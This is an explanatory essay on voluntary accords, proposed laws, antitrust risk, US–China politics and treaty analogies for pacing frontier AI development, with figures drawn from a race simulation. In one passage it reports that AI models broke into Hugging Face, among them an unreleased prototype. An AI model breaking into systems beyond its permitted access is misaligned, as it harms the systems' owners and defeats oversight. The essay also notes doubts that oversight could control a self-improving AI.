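The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, as the Associated Press noted in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

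The promises could still have some legal effect. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive the public, could punish a signatory for breaking a promise. That seems possible if a company claims to have an outside auditor and does not. It would be much harder to show that a company's controls were not "robust" enough.

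On 9 November, France, Canada and four other governments joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, which is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, did not object to its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

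Amodei's later essays moved from voluntary coordination towards law. In November, he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Such a law would bind every company it covered, including those that had not signed a voluntary agreement. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The proposal is not currently binding, but Anthropic says it has voluntarily taken some first steps, and outside evaluators have begun working inside the company.

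### What audits do to a race

In Gan's model, the White House accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the four layers into law would not change this.

The accord could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety research. When every laboratory in Gan's simulation raises its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. The laboratories also increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because the work has become less dangerous.

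The two kinds of research then together use all of the laboratories' computing power and leave none for customers. This is possible only because Gan gives no value to customer revenue before the race ends. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably have less room to speed up.

Better safety methods have a similar effect in the simulation. When each month of safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the laboratories speed up, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 per cent. It would fall to 63 per cent if they kept their original speed.

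Even so, extra safety research by all three laboratories reduces the risk by 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18 points that one laboratory achieves by almost stopping its capability research. Good audits could therefore be valuable even if they never slowed anyone. But the accord sets no minimum for safety research and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Gan's figures show what a large increase in safety effort might achieve, but we don't know how large an increase the accord will bring.

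### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

An agreement on speed needs a limit that somebody can measure. Counting chips is not enough, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve customers. Better algorithms also let a company do more with the chips it has. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so a company's effective computing power grows ninefold. If an agreement froze the number of chips, better algorithms would still triple effective computing power.

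Strict limits can be especially hard to enforce. Under Gan's formulas, a laboratory bound by his common rule that secretly spent 1 per cent of its computing power on capability research, instead of the permitted 0.06 per cent, would finish in about 46 months instead of 69. Its chance of winning would rise from 33 to about 74 per cent. To catch it, inspectors would have to detect the misuse of less than 1 per cent of its computing power.

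A looser rule would be easier to check but could mean accepting much more danger. If each laboratory could spend 7.7 per cent, the finish would be delayed by a year, and secretly spending one percentage point more would save less than a month. That limit would also leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Embedded evaluators could inspect training plans and records of how a company uses its chips. Amodei compares them with bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff. But evaluators with access may still fail to get problems fixed. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not force the bank to fix them in time. AI evaluators would also need to be free to report violations, without revealing a company's methods to its competitors.

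Hidden progress weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it is also a problem in practice. One of the AI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype, more capable than the model OpenAI had just launched. An agreement that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

### When slowing down looks like a cartel

American competition law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its justification. Felstead warns that courts might treat a coordinated pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

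The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses by itself faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact between companies is much riskier. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor, which would test their models and tell them when to stop. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still stop another company's work. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists.

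Companies might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it was for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers, who had claimed that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more sympathetic if the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers.

Gan distinguishes a limit on capability research from a traditional cartel. A cartel sells less in order to charge more, but the limit would free computing power for serving customers. Those customers would wait longer for better models, though, and Gan's model cannot show whether they would gain overall because it has no prices.

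Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from cooperating even if they would eventually win. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state governments can sue even when federal officials choose not to. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

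The subscribers will probably need evidence beyond the similar statements, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to support a claim of conspiracy. A written agreement to slow down would do more for safety than a series of speeches, but it would also give the subscribers a much stronger case.

Felstead suggests that federal agencies could issue guidance on safety agreements, though such guidance would not bind the states. He considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a particular threshold, companies would be obeying the law and would not need a private agreement.

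### The United States and China

If American companies slowed down while Chinese companies kept their current speed, the Americans could delay the most advanced AI by at most the length of their lead. Estimates of that lead range from about four to eight months, which is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The delay could be longer if Chinese companies slowed down once they had nobody to copy, or if restrictions on chip sales held them back, but it would be difficult to rely on either.

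The American government supports some cooperation but opposes global control. In September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. During a Chinese state visit a year later, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November 2026 Trump said, according to Reuters, that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

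China's government says it wants international rules on AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal commits China to slowing its own companies.

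These positions do not rule out an agreement that binds both countries, and a hotline might help them build the trust to negotiate one. But Amodei's plan fits poorly with China's stated objections. He wants companies in democracies to coordinate with each other, wants the United States to keep restricting chip sales, and presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably see a slowdown on those terms as an attempt to keep China in second place.

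### Who gains from a slowdown

Some opponents suspect that AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors, or that they talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. O'Callahan (2026) rejects these accusations in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and he believes the other signatories he knows are sincere.

The critics are right that a slowdown could help the companies, even if the employees proposing it are sincere. In Gan's simulation, the common rule more than triples the laboratories' combined expected payoff, from about 24 to 79 per cent of what they would receive if they reached the finish immediately and without danger. But they gain there because a catastrophe becomes less likely, which would benefit other people too.

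The effect on competition depends on what the rule restricts. A limit on the most powerful models could weaken the leaders by holding them back while others caught up. A freeze on every company's growth would keep companies in their current positions. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes pacing easier for leading companies to accept, but it also gives smaller rivals a reason to examine the details.

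Delay also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. Amodei's father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. If advanced AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as he believes possible, even a one-year slowdown could lead to many more deaths. Rivals considering a slowdown have to weigh those deaths against any reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

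Other critics think the proposals are much too weak. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that the July statement plays down the danger. Some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, while others put it above 90. Soares says that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. He also doubts that security measures and oversight could control an AI system that was rapidly improving itself.

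Mowshowitz agrees that the statement is soft, but he thinks this allowed people with different views to sign it. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, yet no laboratory paused. The 2026 statement won more support inside the companies because it called for less. It is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option to slow down, but not that they or their employers would accept a limit that required sacrifices.

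### Why the ozone treaty worked

Rivals have sometimes agreed to give up a profitable product. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments began to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They first planned to halve the use of the main CFCs within about a decade, then strengthened the treaty until it required them to end almost all production. Every member of the United Nations has joined it.

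A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had resisted regulation, but in 1986 it supported international limits. It could develop substitutes, and an international rule would stop foreign competitors from selling cheap CFCs while American law restricted DuPont. Most customers gave up little, because they could still buy refrigerators that worked.

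Members of the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out could keep making the chemicals but would lose many of its customers. Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer countries switch to substitutes.

The United States had good reason to cut its CFCs even if other countries stayed out of the treaty or cheated on it. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States acted alone, the estimated benefits were still more than $1.3 trillion.

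AI meets the condition about producers fairly well. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers. This concentration would help most with limiting future models, since nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

AI has no equivalent of a safe replacement gas. A business may be happy with last year's model, but a developer that wants to be first cannot get that advantage from a slower project. A company that holds back alone also gives up much of its chance of winning for a modest reduction in risk. A government might find this trade-off more acceptable because it would count deaths among its citizens that a company leaves out.

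Withholding advanced chips could serve as the trade penalty, if suppliers sold them only to countries that accepted the same limits. Countries could escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by joining it, but under current U.S. restrictions, China cannot regain full access to American chips by slowing its AI development. Offering that access would give China a reason to agree, though it would also help Chinese companies catch up if the agreement later broke down.

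Cheating would be harder to detect than it was with CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and air measurements later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell as the authorities tightened enforcement. Satellites can find a large data centre and show roughly how much power it uses, but not what its chips are doing.
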